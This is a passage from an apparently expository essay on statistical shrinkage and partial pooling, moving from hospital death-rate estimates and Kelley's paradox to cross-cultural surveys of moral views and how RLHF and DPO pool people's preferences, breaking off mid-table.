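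Ash and colleagues raise two further objections. A hospital may have few patients because it performed badly in the past, in which case its caseload partly results from the quality the model is meant to estimate. Small hospitals may also look worse because their patients are sicker in ways the records don't show. The heart-attack data make this plausible. Before matching, patients at small hospitals were 84 years old on average, compared with 78 at large ones, and almost twice as many had dementia. Matching removed the recorded differences, but unrecorded ones may remain.

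The committee neither endorsed nor rejected using the number of cases to set the centre. It saw a stronger argument for using the number of beds, which depends less on recent performance. George and colleagues found that death rates were also strongly associated with the number of beds.

Ash and colleagues insist on separating the centre, which helps to estimate a hospital's death rate, from the standard used to judge that rate. In their view, a hospital's size may help to estimate how many of its patients die, but it should not affect how many deaths count as normal for those patients. A small hospital with a high death rate then gets an accurate estimate and is held to the same standard as a large hospital with similar patients.

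These objections are mostly about credit and blame, and don't show that the predictions are wrong. The centre that depends on the number of cases clearly gives better forecasts of deaths. A patient choosing a hospital should prefer it, although a director facing a penalty could reasonably ask for more evidence about that particular hospital.

### What carries over to moral views

The error in Hospital Compare arose because the hospitals with the least data also tended to have higher death rates. Surveys can have the same problem. Countries with few respondents may be poorer, more rural or more religious, and people who abandon a survey after two questions may differ from those who finish it. If so, a single world centre will be most misleading for these countries and people, because their estimates depend on it most.

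The aggregate check also applies here. Suppose a model's estimates for people in twenty thinly sampled countries average 60, but answers from the same people that the modeller didn't use to fit the model average 45. Each country may have too little data to show that its own estimate is wrong, but the twenty together show that the centre is too high. The modeller should run this check for every trait that might matter, because a model that passes when people are grouped by country can still fail when they are grouped by religion.

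The two cases also differ in how estimates can be checked. A death is a recorded event that doesn't depend on how anyone words a question, whereas a moral survey can be checked only against more answers, which may share its faults, such as a bad translation or a wish to please the interviewer. Even if later answers matched the estimate perfectly, they would confirm it only as an estimate of present judgments, not of reflective judgments or moral truth.

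People also agree about which hospitals are better, since everyone wants fewer deaths. When a model moves its estimate for a small hospital toward the average of other small hospitals, it makes that hospital look worse. Moving an estimate for a Bolivian toward the Bolivian average doesn't imply anything about whether Bolivians are right. But in both cases, a modeller can use the average as a centre without making it a standard.

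### Kelley's paradox

The complaint of the good small hospital also comes up in educational testing. In the 1920s the psychologist Truman Kelley published a formula for estimating a person's true score from one test result:

estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group mean

Reliability is the share of variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between people, so it equals τ² / (τ² + V). Kelley's formula is therefore the partial pooling formula with reliability as the own-data weight w.

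The paradox appears when two groups have different means. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.8, and two candidates both score 600. The estimate is 580 for the candidate whose group has a mean of 500, and 560 for the one whose group has a mean of 400. Wainer and Brown (2007), in *Three Statistical Paradoxes in the Interpretation of Group Differences*, illustrate the problem with the scores of Black and white students on the admission test for American medical schools and on a later licensing exam, which lets them check what the same admission score predicts in each group.

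The effect is much larger in a moral survey with one answer per person, because a single answer has a reliability of only 0.31. The earlier regions A and B have averages of 70 and 30. If someone from each answers 60, regional centres give the person from A an estimate of 67 and the person from B an estimate of 39. Someone in B who answers 100, the strongest possible approval, gets 52, only slightly more than the 48 for someone in A who answers 0.

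This looks absurd, but a common centre makes estimates wrong on average for at least one region. Among people who answer 60 once, the average true approval is 67 in A and 39 in B, so no single estimate can be right on average for both. A common centre of 50 gives them all an estimate of 55, which is about 12 points too low for A and 15 too high for B. A modeller can treat equal answers equally and also be right on average about each group only if the groups have the same average or the answers contain no noise. The extremely low estimates for people in B who answer 100 also result partly from the normal distribution, and the caps and heavy-tailed distributions described earlier would make them less extreme.

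More data weakens the conflict. If the two people each answer 36 times and average 60, their estimates are 61 and 58.

### Statistical discrimination

The economist Edmund Phelps used the same formula in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972) to explain how an employer could discriminate without disliking anybody. The employer wants to know an applicant's ability but sees only a noisy test score and the applicant's race or sex. An employer who believes that one group is less qualified on average, and who finds it costly to learn more about each applicant, will estimate a lower ability for a member of that group than for someone outside it with the same score. Economists call this statistical discrimination.

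Phelps also considers groups whose test scores differ in reliability. The employer should then rely less on scores from the group that the test measures less reliably. As a result, the employer underestimates that group's best members and overestimates its weakest, even if the two groups have the same average.

A badly translated questionnaire could make a region's moral views look more uniform than they are. Suppose the noise variance of an answer is 900 in region A but 1,800 in region B, where the translation was used. The own-data weight is then 0.31 in A and 0.18 in B. Somebody in A whose answer is 40 points from the regional average gets an estimate 12 points from it, while somebody in B whose answer is equally far from B's average gets an estimate 7 points from it. B looks more uniform than A, although people disagree just as much in both regions. Improving the translation would help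 B's dissenters more than choosing a better centre would.

Accuracy is not a complete defence of statistical discrimination. The employer's belief may be false, and an employer who turns down most applicants from a group collects little evidence that could correct it. The belief can also be self-fulfilling. In a later model by the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, workers who expect employers to doubt them have less reason to acquire skills, which makes employers' low opinion correct. Something similar could happen if an AI system used regional averages to decide which moral arguments to show people. Everyone in a region would see similar arguments, and their later answers might move closer to the average the system had assumed.

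Phelps's employer uses race or sex as a substitute for information about ability, which people of every group want employers to recognise. A value model, by contrast, uses the group to estimate a view that many members may be proud to share. An estimate near the regional average describes most of B's members accurately, and replacing it with a world average would misrepresent them. Only members who disagree with their neighbours have reason to complain about the regional estimate.

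### The claim to be treated as an individual

Many people would say that it is wrong to judge someone by their group, even if the judgment is usually accurate. Applied to value models, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model that moves someone's estimate toward a group average judges that person partly by other people's views.
2. On matters that people decide for themselves, they have a claim that others judge them by their own choices.
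3. Moral views are such a matter.
4. Therefore, moving someone's estimate toward a group average wrongs that person, unless there is a strong enough reason to do it.

The first premise is true, but it applies to every estimate that uses evidence from other people. A modeller who treats 90 as strong approval relies on how people generally use the scale, and one who gives a single answer little weight has usually learned from other respondents how noisy answers are. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen makes this kind of objection in *"We Are All Different"* (2011). On the account he discusses, treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics about groups. A modeller who knows where a person lives but ignores it would, on this account, treat that person less as an individual.

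This account explains what is wrong with lazy stereotypes, which ignore easily available evidence. But it also implies that a company that bought a person's medical, financial and browsing records to predict their moral views would be treating them more as an individual than one that left them alone. Many people would find the first company more disrespectful, so using more information can't be all that respect requires.

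The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson defends a narrower version of the second premise in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013). He links the claim to autonomy, a person's capacity to shape their own life, and sets two conditions. Others must give reasonable weight to available, relevant evidence of how a person has used that capacity, and they must not judge the person's choices in a way that belittles the person's ability to choose. Neither condition rules out using statistics about groups.

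Partial pooling can satisfy both conditions, because it gives a person's own answers some weight from the start and nearly all the weight once there are enough of them. Complete pooling within a region doesn't, because it would still give an estimate of 30 for a person in B who had answered 90 a thousand times. Intermediate weights are harder to judge. A weight of 0.31 on the person's own data may be the most accurate for a single answer, but whether that is a "reasonable" weight for a stated conviction is a moral judgment. Someone could argue that a deliberate statement about right and wrong deserves more deference than an equally noisy measurement of height. The reply is that deference is valuable only if the answer expresses the person's view, and a low weight reflects the chance that it doesn't.

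The third premise is the most secure. People can't choose the year they were born, but they can question the morality they grew up with, and some give up family and friends by doing so. A defender of group centres could point out that most people keep the views around them without much thought. That makes the group average more accurate, but it doesn't weaken the claim of those who thought about these views and disagreed.

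Even if all three premises hold, they don't favour a world centre over a regional one. Humanity is also a group, so an estimate that moves toward its average also reflects other people's views. The only way to avoid this is not to pool at all, but that means treating every careless answer as a conviction. The argument is better understood as a requirement that the modeller look for evidence that a person differs from the group, and take it seriously.

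The strength of that demand depends on how the estimate will be used. An error about one member does that person very little harm if the estimates serve only to calculate a regional average, but the harm could be serious if an AI system uses the estimate to decide how to advise the person on a divorce. The choice of group also matters. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination covers only socially salient groups, those that affect how people treat one another in many areas of life. Grouping people by birth month might be pointless, but grouping them by caste or race can reinforce an existing hierarchy.

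### A secular woman from a religious region

Suppose region B is religious and the question is whether divorce is acceptable, on which region A averages 70 and B averages 30. A tenth of the people in B are secular and average 66, while the rest average 26. A secular woman from B has a true approval of 70. On a second question, whether adult children should take in their ageing parents, A averages 40 and B averages 80. Secular and religious people in B agree on this, and her true approval is 80.

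The table shows her estimates if her answers average exactly what she thinks. The world average counts the two regions equally.

| Centre | Divorce, one answer | Divorce, nine answers | Parents, one answer | Parents, nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World average | 59 | 68 | 69 | 78 |
| Average of her region | 42 | 62 | 80 | 80 |
| Average of secular people in her region | 67 | 69 | 80 | 80 |
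| Her true approval | 70 | 70 | 80 | 80 |

Either centre can misrepresent a woman who has left her religion, approves of divorce and is committed to caring for her parents. Pulling her views toward the regional average turns her approval of divorce into mild disapproval, as if she were a somewhat liberal believer. Pulling them toward the world average gives a closer estimate of her view on divorce but weakens her commitment to caring for her parents, as if leaving her religion had also made her less attached to her region's customs. Neither centre is better for her on every question. How often this happens depends on how much moral views vary within countries compared with between them.

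For region B as a whole, the regional centre is still more accurate on divorce. When each person gives one answer, the world centre has a lower expected error for only about 19 percent of people in B, those whose true approval of divorce is above 46. The estimate for the secular woman is typically off by 18 points with the world centre, 29 with the regional centre, and 30 with her single answer alone, so pooling with her region barely improves it.

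A narrower group can make her estimate less accurate. In many countries women are more religious than men. If women in B average 26 on divorce and men average 34, moving her estimate after one answer toward the average for women in her region lowers it from 42 to 39. Reichenbach's advice would favour this centre, and it would make estimates slightly more accurate across the region, but it moves hers further from what she thinks.

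The modeller can do much better by asking her whether she is religious. That fact and a single answer about divorce give an estimate of 67, whereas the regional centre and nine answers about divorce give only 62. A model could also try to infer from her answers that she is secular. But after one answer of 70, the probability that she is secular is only about 20 percent, and the estimate stays at 42. After nine answers, that probability is about 62 percent, and the estimate rises to 65.

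By Lippert-Rasmussen's test, a modeller who has a woman's answer about religion but uses only her region fails to treat her as an individual. Eidelson's first condition gives the same result, and the reason is clearer if she grew up religious and left, because leaving is evidence of how she has shaped her own life. Neither account implies that a modeller who had no way of knowing her answer has wronged her. Admitting to having no religion is dangerous in some places, so researchers may be right not to ask, and secular people may decline to answer or say they are believers. A model that then uses the regional average, or the average for believers, will misrepresent the people who had the most reason to hide their views.

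## How much moral views differ between and within cultures

Whether a model should pull toward a regional or a world average depends on how much people disagree within countries and how much countries differ from one another. In large international surveys, most of the disagreement on most questions is among people in the same country, so a country's average is a weak guide to what any one person there thinks. But a survey of a thousand people still measures that average precisely, so disagreement within countries is not in itself a reason to move them toward a world average.

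### From disagreement to shrinkage

Researchers summarise the split as the country share of variance:

country share = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

Suppose countries' true averages have a standard deviation of 12 points on the 0-to-100 approval scale, or a variance of 144. As in the earlier examples, people's true approval within each country has a variance of 400, and the noise in a single answer has a variance of 900. The total variance is 1,444, so the country share is 10 percent.

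With a share of this size, nationality is only a slight clue to a person's views. A random person from a country whose average approval is 12 points above the world average will be more approving than a random person from a country at the world average about 66 percent of the time. If countries didn't differ, the figure would be 50 percent.

The country's average is much easier to estimate, because individual differences cancel out across respondents. For a country share r and n respondents, the weighting formula becomes

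w = n / (n + (1 − r)/r)

If differences between countries account for 10 percent of the variance in answers, the estimate for a country gives its own average a weight of n/(n + 9), where n is the number of respondents, and gives the world average the rest. The country's average gets about 99 percent of the weight with 1,000 respondents and about 53 percent with ten. If the world average is 50 and the country's respondents average 30, the estimate is 30.2 with 1,000 respondents and 39.5 with ten.

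| Country share | Own-data weight, 10 respondents | 100 respondents | 1,000 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 25% | 77% | 97% | 99.7% |

These figures assume a simple random sample. Interviewers often visit several households in the same neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to resemble one another, so 1,000 interviews may give only as much information as 500 independent ones. At a country share of 10 percent, that lowers the weight from 99 to 98 percent.

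Nearly all of the shrinkage applies to small peoples, subgroups and individuals, because well-surveyed nations need almost none. Suppose a minority makes up 1 percent of a country, so a national sample of 1,000 includes ten of its members. If differences between such groups account for 5 percent of the variance in answers within the country, the minority's average gets a weight of 34 percent and moves two-thirds of the way toward the national average. To give it a weight of 90 percent, researchers would need 171 respondents from the minority, which means randomly sampling about 17,000 people or deliberately recruiting more of its members. A single person who answers once moves 69 percent of the way toward the national average.

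### What countries have in common

The main source for these comparisons is the World Values Survey, which researchers have repeated since 1981. Its most recent completed wave includes 19 moral questions about topics such as divorce, euthanasia, political violence and cheating on taxes. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compares language models' answers with each country's average response to each question. Averaging is a common way to use the survey, but it leaves out the disagreement within each country.

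Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined differences both between and within countries, using three datasets that measure values in different ways. One covers 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, another 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries, and the third 84,887 people in World Values Survey samples from 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence as highly important. Only conformity varied as one would expect if each country had its own shared view. They conclude that strong claims that culture determines values are wrong.

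Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found a widely shared ranking of values. They compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations with schoolteachers in 56 nations and college students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) usually ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83 percent of the samples, the ranking had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the shared ranking.

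People agree more easily on abstract values than on what those values require. Two people can both value family highly and disagree about whether an unhappy couple should divorce. People in different countries might also have different things in mind when they endorse the same value. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* tested this by asking people for concrete examples of values. In most cases the examples varied more within countries than between them, and people could usually match examples from another country to the right value. The names of values seem to mean roughly the same things across countries, but this doesn't show that people would agree on what to do when two values conflict.

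Research on related subjects gives some idea of how low the country share can be. In *Personality traits across countries*, nationality explained an average of 1.8 percent of the variance in personality traits. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* covers how much moral worth people give to nature and to other humans. Its data include nationally representative samples totalling 640,178 people. At least a quarter of participants valued nature over humans, and about 35 percent valued humans over nature. National characteristics explained 5 to 7 percent of the variance, but the full country share may be higher because countries can also differ in ways those characteristics don't capture.

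None of these figures justifies pulling a well-surveyed country's average far toward the world average. Even if only 1.8 percent of the variation lies between countries, an estimate based on 1,000 respondents would give about 95 percent of the weight to the country's own average. But when the between-country share is low, the world average predicts an individual's values almost as well as the national average does, so it matters less which of the two a model pulls individuals toward.

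### What divides them

Countries differ much more over sex, family and the end of life. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analyzed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions included in every wave of the World Values Survey. National averages moved apart on 27 of the 40. They diverged most on whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are justifiable, and on whether obedience is an important quality in a child.

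The standard deviation of national averages rose by 141 percent for views on homosexuality, 94 percent for prostitution, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for obedience. Changes in which countries took part could explain some of the increase but not all of it, because Jackson and Medvedev also found divergence among 33 countries that supplied data in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Most of the increase came in the first five waves, and differences then levelled off.

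A value model's estimate of τ² can therefore be badly out of date if it is old. A 141 percent rise in the standard deviation multiplies the variance by almost six. If the country share for homosexuality had started at 5 percent and disagreement within countries had stayed the same, the share would now be about 23 percent. The average of ten respondents should then get a weight of 75 percent, but a model still using the old variance would give it 34 percent.

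The average of two countries can stay nearly the same while their views move apart. In Australia's first survey, 39 percent of people called obedience an important quality in children, compared with 32 percent in Pakistan's first survey. In the most recent surveys, the figures were 18 percent in Australia and 49 percent in Pakistan. The average barely moved, from 35.5 to 33.5 percent, but it is now 15.5 points away from each country's figure, up from 3.5 points.

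Jackson and Medvedev also found that geographically close countries have become more alike in their values. If that continues, it will make more sense to pull estimates for countries with little survey data toward their regional average, and the world average will become less suitable for this purpose.

Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms for ordinary behaviour in places such as offices and parks. Societies that put more weight on care and liberty than on values such as purity were more permissive in general, especially about behaviour people consider vulgar, but less permissive about behaviour that has bad consequences for others in a particular situation. If such a society has few respondents, shrinking its averages toward the world's makes it look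 stricter than it is about vulgarity and laxer than it is about inconsiderate behaviour. Because these errors run in opposite directions, a single adjustment for how permissive the society is would not correct both.

Nationality explains little of the variance between people, but *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) suggests that gender, age, education and income explain even less. It compares World Values Survey answers from matched pairs of groups that differ in country or in one of these other traits. Setting ties aside, changing the country shifted answers more than changing the gender in about 92 percent of comparisons, and more than changing education, the trait that came closest to country, in about 82 percent. The comparison left out religion, the trait that mattered most for the secular woman in the earlier example.

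### Moral dilemmas

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions about which people a self-driving car should spare. They measured nine preferences, such as sparing more lives or sparing pedestrians who cross legally, each as a difference in probability. For example, respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones. Even with a preference this strong, roughly a quarter of these decisions favoured the elderly.

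Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin American countries, France and some territories with French influence. The preferences for sparing the young and people of high social status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and stronger preferences for sparing women and physically fit people. The three clusters differed little in their preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for sparing people who obey the law.

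The clusters don't show how large these differences are. Before grouping the countries, Awad and colleagues put all nine preferences on a standard scale, so a preference that hardly varied between countries counted as much as one that varied a lot. They also treated every country as equally well measured, although the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125. Some countries with few respondents may be in the wrong cluster by chance, and partial pooling before the grouping would have reduced that risk. A country's average could serve as the group norm in a model like Kim and colleagues', but the clusters don't show how closely individuals follow it.

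Individual traits had little effect on these preferences. Among the 492,921 respondents who described themselves, age, gender, education, income, politics and religion all had effects below 0.1 on the same probability scale, and none reversed any of the nine preferences.

A second study used the older trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless somebody intervenes at the cost of one life. For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected responses to three versions from 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country. In Switch, someone can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one worker. Loop is similar, except that the worker's body stops the trolley. In Footbridge, someone has to push a large man into the trolley's path.

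In every country, people accepted the sacrifice most often in Switch, less often in Loop and least often in Footbridge. The average acceptance rates across countries were 81, 72 and 51 percent. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) also found that features of the situation affect judgments in Eastern, Southern and Western countries.

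The gap between Switch and Loop seemed to vary considerably among countries with few respondents, but this variation faded among those with more, as one would expect if the differences were mostly noise. Chance alone typically moves a percentage by about 3 points in a sample of 200. The gap between Loop and Footbridge was larger, and its variation did not fade in larger samples. A modeller should therefore pool countries heavily when estimating how much worse people consider Loop than Switch, and much less when estimating what they think of pushing the man.

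A shared ranking shows which of two actions people prefer, but not whether they find either one acceptable. In the study, acceptance of Footbridge averaged 51 percent, so a modest difference in acceptance can produce opposite majorities in two countries that rank the three cases identically. The correlations that Schwartz and Bardi report also leave out level, since a country's correlation with the common ranking wouldn't change if everybody there rated every value one point higher.

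The choice of countries can exaggerate differences between cultures. Earlier studies of the trolley problem often compared the United States with China or Japan. Awad and colleagues found that Americans are among the Westerners most willing to sacrifice one person to save several, while Chinese and Japanese respondents are among the least willing in Asia. Comparing only these countries probably overstated the gap between East and West.

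### Cultural distance

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, adapted a measure of genetic difference between populations to compare two countries' answers across many questions at once. They applied it to 170,247 World Values Survey respondents in 80 countries. For each question, the distance is

distance = (H_T − H_G) / H_T

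H_T is the chance that two people drawn from both countries combined give different answers, and H_G is the chance for two people from the same country. If two-thirds of one country and one-third of another answer yes, H_T is 0.50, H_G is 0.44 and the distance is 0.11. The distance is in effect the share of variance that lies between countries, calculated for two countries at a time.

The table gives several of the distances. Its last column shows what each would mean if the two countries split in opposite directions on a single yes-or-no question.

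| Countries | Distance | Equivalent share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 0.026 | 58% and 42% |
| United States and Japan | 0.115 | 67% and 33% |
| United States and China | 0.150 | 69% and 31% |
| United States and Egypt | 0.234 | 74% and 26% |
| Sweden and Colombia | 0.261 | 76% and 24% |

Egypt differs most from the United States in these data, yet about three-quarters of the variation among Americans and Egyptians is within the two countries. In the earlier example of regions A and B, with averages of 70 and 30, differences between the regions account for 24 percent of the variation if the regions count equally. So those regions are about as different as the United States and Egypt, and most pairs of countries are more alike.

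Sweden and Colombia are at similar distances from the United States (0.115 and 0.102) and from China (0.186 and 0.182), but very far from each other. Two countries can be equally unusual in opposite ways, so their distances from a world average don't show whether they would make good peers for each other.

Some countries are also more varied internally than others. Muthukrishna and colleagues found an average distance between regions of 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. The distance between India as a whole and the United States is only 0.093, so two Indian regions typically differ more from each other than the two national populations do. Some regional samples had as few as 100 people, but sampling noise at that size adds only about 0.005. Language differences between Indian regions could add more, because they change the wording of the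 questions. Even so, moving an Indian region's estimate toward the national average requires a much larger assumption than doing the same for an American region.

Two countries can be close on average and still differ widely on one question. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, reported by Deseret News (2026), 47 percent of Americans rated the morality of others in their country as good, compared with around 90 percent of Canadians. On that question, the distance between the two countries would be about 0.2, close to the average distance between the United States and Egypt. A modeller who chooses peers by overall cultural distance should still check how similar they are on the question at hand.

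### What can inflate or hide the differences

All these figures describe answers, which can differ between countries even when views don't, or look alike when views differ.

Noise in individual answers makes the country share look too small. In the example with a share of 10 percent, most of the variance within countries is noise. Without the noise, the variance is 144 between countries and 400 within them, so countries account for 26 percent of the variance in people's true views. If researchers averaged each person's answers to nine similar questions, the share would be 22 percent. The differences between countries are the same in all three calculations. Studies of single questions and studies of scores built from many questions can therefore report very different country shares for the same populations.

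*Response style*, meaning how people use a scale regardless of what they think, can make the country share of the variance look larger or smaller. Suppose 80 percent of people in two countries approve of divorce. In one country, approvers answer 90 and disapprovers 10, for an average of 74. In the other, people avoid the ends of the scale and answer 70 or 30, for an average of 62. If people in the two countries feel equally strongly, the 12-point gap comes entirely from style. Differences in style among people in the same country instead add to the variance within it, which makes the country share look smaller.

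To reduce the effect of style, Muthukrishna and colleagues merged answers such as "very important" and "rather important" before calculating distances. In the divorce example, this would remove the false gap, but it would also remove a real one if people in the first country held stronger views. Muthukrishna and colleagues acknowledge that their distances reflect only opposite views, not differences of degree.

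GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends another correction in its documentation for the Human Values Scale, which has people rate values from 1 to 6. The analyst subtracts each person's average rating from all of their ratings. This makes someone who rates benevolence 6 and power 4 look the same as someone who rates them 4 and 2. That is right if the second person merely avoids high ratings, but it erases a real difference if they care less about both values. Centred scores compare priorities, so a modeller shouldn't use them to decide how strongly a country holds a value.

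Fischer and Schwartz report that response styles don't explain the consensus they found. This supports the evidence for shared priorities, but it doesn't show whether a 12-point gap on a particular moral question reflects a real difference in views.

Translation raises a deeper problem. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same view give the same answer on average, whichever country they live in. One can write each answer as

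answer = offset + slope × view + noise

If the slope is the same everywhere, researchers can compare how much people disagree, but to compare national averages, they also need the offset to be the same. If a translator renders "justifiable" with a word closer to "admirable", every answer in that country drops, and the country looks more disapproving than it is. A confusing translation can also lower the slope, so the country's average moves less when its views change. This can hide a real difference from other countries. *Personality traits across countries* reports that the items in its questionnaire group together in similar ways across countries, but that can happen even when the offsets differ.

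Interviewing more people doesn't remove an error of this kind. Suppose the variance between national averages is 144, of which 44 comes from differences in wording and scale use that are unrelated to people's views. The best weight on a country's own average is then at most 100/144, or 69 percent, however many respondents it has. With that weight, a country that averages 30 should move to about 36 if the world average is 50. The weight of 99 percent is right for predicting how more people in that country would answer the same questionnaire, but it is right for estimating what they think only if the questions work the same way everywhere. Repeating the survey can't separate the 44 from the 100, so researchers need other evidence, such as a second translation or a different kind of measurement.

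The Moral Machine provides some evidence that moral views really do differ between countries. Awad and colleagues found the same three clusters of countries when they included only respondents who had relied on the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so translated descriptions can't have produced the clusters. Countries' distance from the United States in Moral Machine preferences also had a correlation of 0.49 with their cultural distance in the World Values Survey. Two such different instruments would be unlikely to agree this well if national differences were mostly artefacts of wording.

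The answer options in a survey can matter as much as the translation. Pew let people say that a behaviour such as drinking alcohol is *not a moral issue*, while the World Values Survey asks how justifiable a behaviour is on a scale from 1 to 10. Someone who thinks drinking is not a moral issue has no obvious place on that scale. A country where many people think this could have the same average as one where people are torn.

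Social pressure can make a country look more uniform than it is. In the trolley study, people were less willing to accept the sacrifice in countries with low relational mobility, where it is hard to replace friends and partners. The correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.67 across the three versions. Awad and colleagues suggest that people there may have more to lose from an unpopular opinion, and that this could stop them from expressing it or from holding it at all. If people only conceal it, the survey understates disagreement within those countries and overstates the country share. Shrinkage toward the national average then also hides the dissenters who did answer openly.

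Surveys also miss some people. Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of those who answered the trolley problems were young, college-educated men. Such people may have more in common across borders than their compatriots do, so the samples may understate differences between countries. The samples could also exaggerate those differences if the website attracted a broad public in some countries and a narrow elite in others.

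The most distinctive moral views may belong to peoples who rarely appear in these surveys. Awad and colleagues cite research showing that most people judge accidental wrongs less harshly than intentional ones, but that this distinction almost disappears in some small-scale societies. A τ² estimated from nations alone will be too small for such societies, which will also probably have few respondents. If ten people from one of them average 10 on a question where the world average is 50, the variance between nations from the earlier example gives an estimate of 29. If small-scale societies differ from the world average by twice as much as nations typically do, the estimate should be 17.

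## How AI training methods pool people's preferences

Developers usually train one chatbot for users in many countries, so they have to decide what it should do when those users' values conflict. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that alignment should be pluralistic, meaning a system should be able to represent diverse values and perspectives.

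### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to be pluralistic. An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers to a question that has no settled answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions the public finds acceptable. A *steerable* model can answer from a particular perspective, such as a culture's or a single user's. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 70 percent of a country finds divorce acceptable, the model answers that it is acceptable 70 percent of the time.

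Overton pluralism requires knowing which views exist, and an average can't show that. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers and keeping those with enough support. The result still depends on how the developer weights different groups in the population. Suppose 1 percent of people in region A and 40 percent in region B hold a view, and the threshold for including it is 10 percent. If A supplies nine-tenths of the respondents, as in the earlier examples, overall support is 4.9 percent and the model leaves the view out. If the two regions count equally, support is 20.5 percent and the model includes it.

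*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the argument that ordinary training is compatible with Overton pluralism because long answers typically include a few perspectives. But those perspectives can all come from the majority. Sorensen and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, where a badly chosen Overton window gives weak positions the same standing as strong ones.

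Partial pooling fits steerable pluralism most directly, because the developer needs an estimate for one person or group and often has little data about them. The choice of which average to pull that estimate toward matters as much as it does in a survey. Sorensen and colleagues note that steering toward a broadly defined group can reduce the people in it to a stereotype.

For distributional pluralism, the developer needs the spread of views as well as the average, and shrinkage can distort the spread. On the earlier approval scale, the standard deviation is 20 points for people's true approval, 36 for single answers, and 11 for the shrunken estimates based on those answers. A model that copied the raw answers would therefore exaggerate disagreement, and one that copied the shrunken estimates would hide almost half of it. The developer should instead use the estimated distribution itself,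 with its variance τ², or add the remaining uncertainty back to each estimate. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that a model that matches a population repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious population to match.

### What the datasets record

Several of the methods below use PRISM, whose participants had multi-turn conversations with chatbots and scored alternative answers. Participants could choose any topic for some conversations, while others had to involve values or a controversial subject. Researchers can turn the scores into 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people. That is about 41 per person, far more than most moral surveys collect, but many of them come from the same few conversations.

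*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which covers several languages and cultures. The dataset's prompts are meant to bring out differences along dimensions that researchers already use to compare cultural values.

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant scored five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. An average of 3.1 people rated each answer, so the dataset, unlike PRISM, can show disagreement about the same text. Raters disagreed at least slightly in 85 percent of cases.

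Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale. Group membership left most of the disagreement unexplained. Raters of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning scored between 0.33 and 0.44 for agreement on toxicity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

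### One reward model for everybody

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains an AI system to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains the system directly on people's choices between answers. In their standard forms, both methods pool preferences completely, because they assume that one ranking of answers suits everybody.

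Training can then turn a small majority into near-unanimity. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of two answers that are almost tied. If slightly more than half of people prefer the first, a system that simply maximises reward always gives the first. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a strength written β. If training works perfectly, the result for two answers is

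final odds = starting odds × (share preferring the first / share preferring the second)^(1/β)

If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 1, the trained system gives each answer as often as people prefer it. But developers using DPO often set β to 0.1, which turns a 51 to 49 split among people into 60 to 40 in the system's answers, and a 60 to 40 split into 98 to 2. Complete pooling removes information about who disagrees but keeps information about how many people do. The variation disappears when the developer optimises the system this strongly for the pooled preference.

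Ali and colleagues tested what happens when developers settle disagreements before training. They trained seven language models with DPO on toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways, and measured how much less toxic the models' answers became.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
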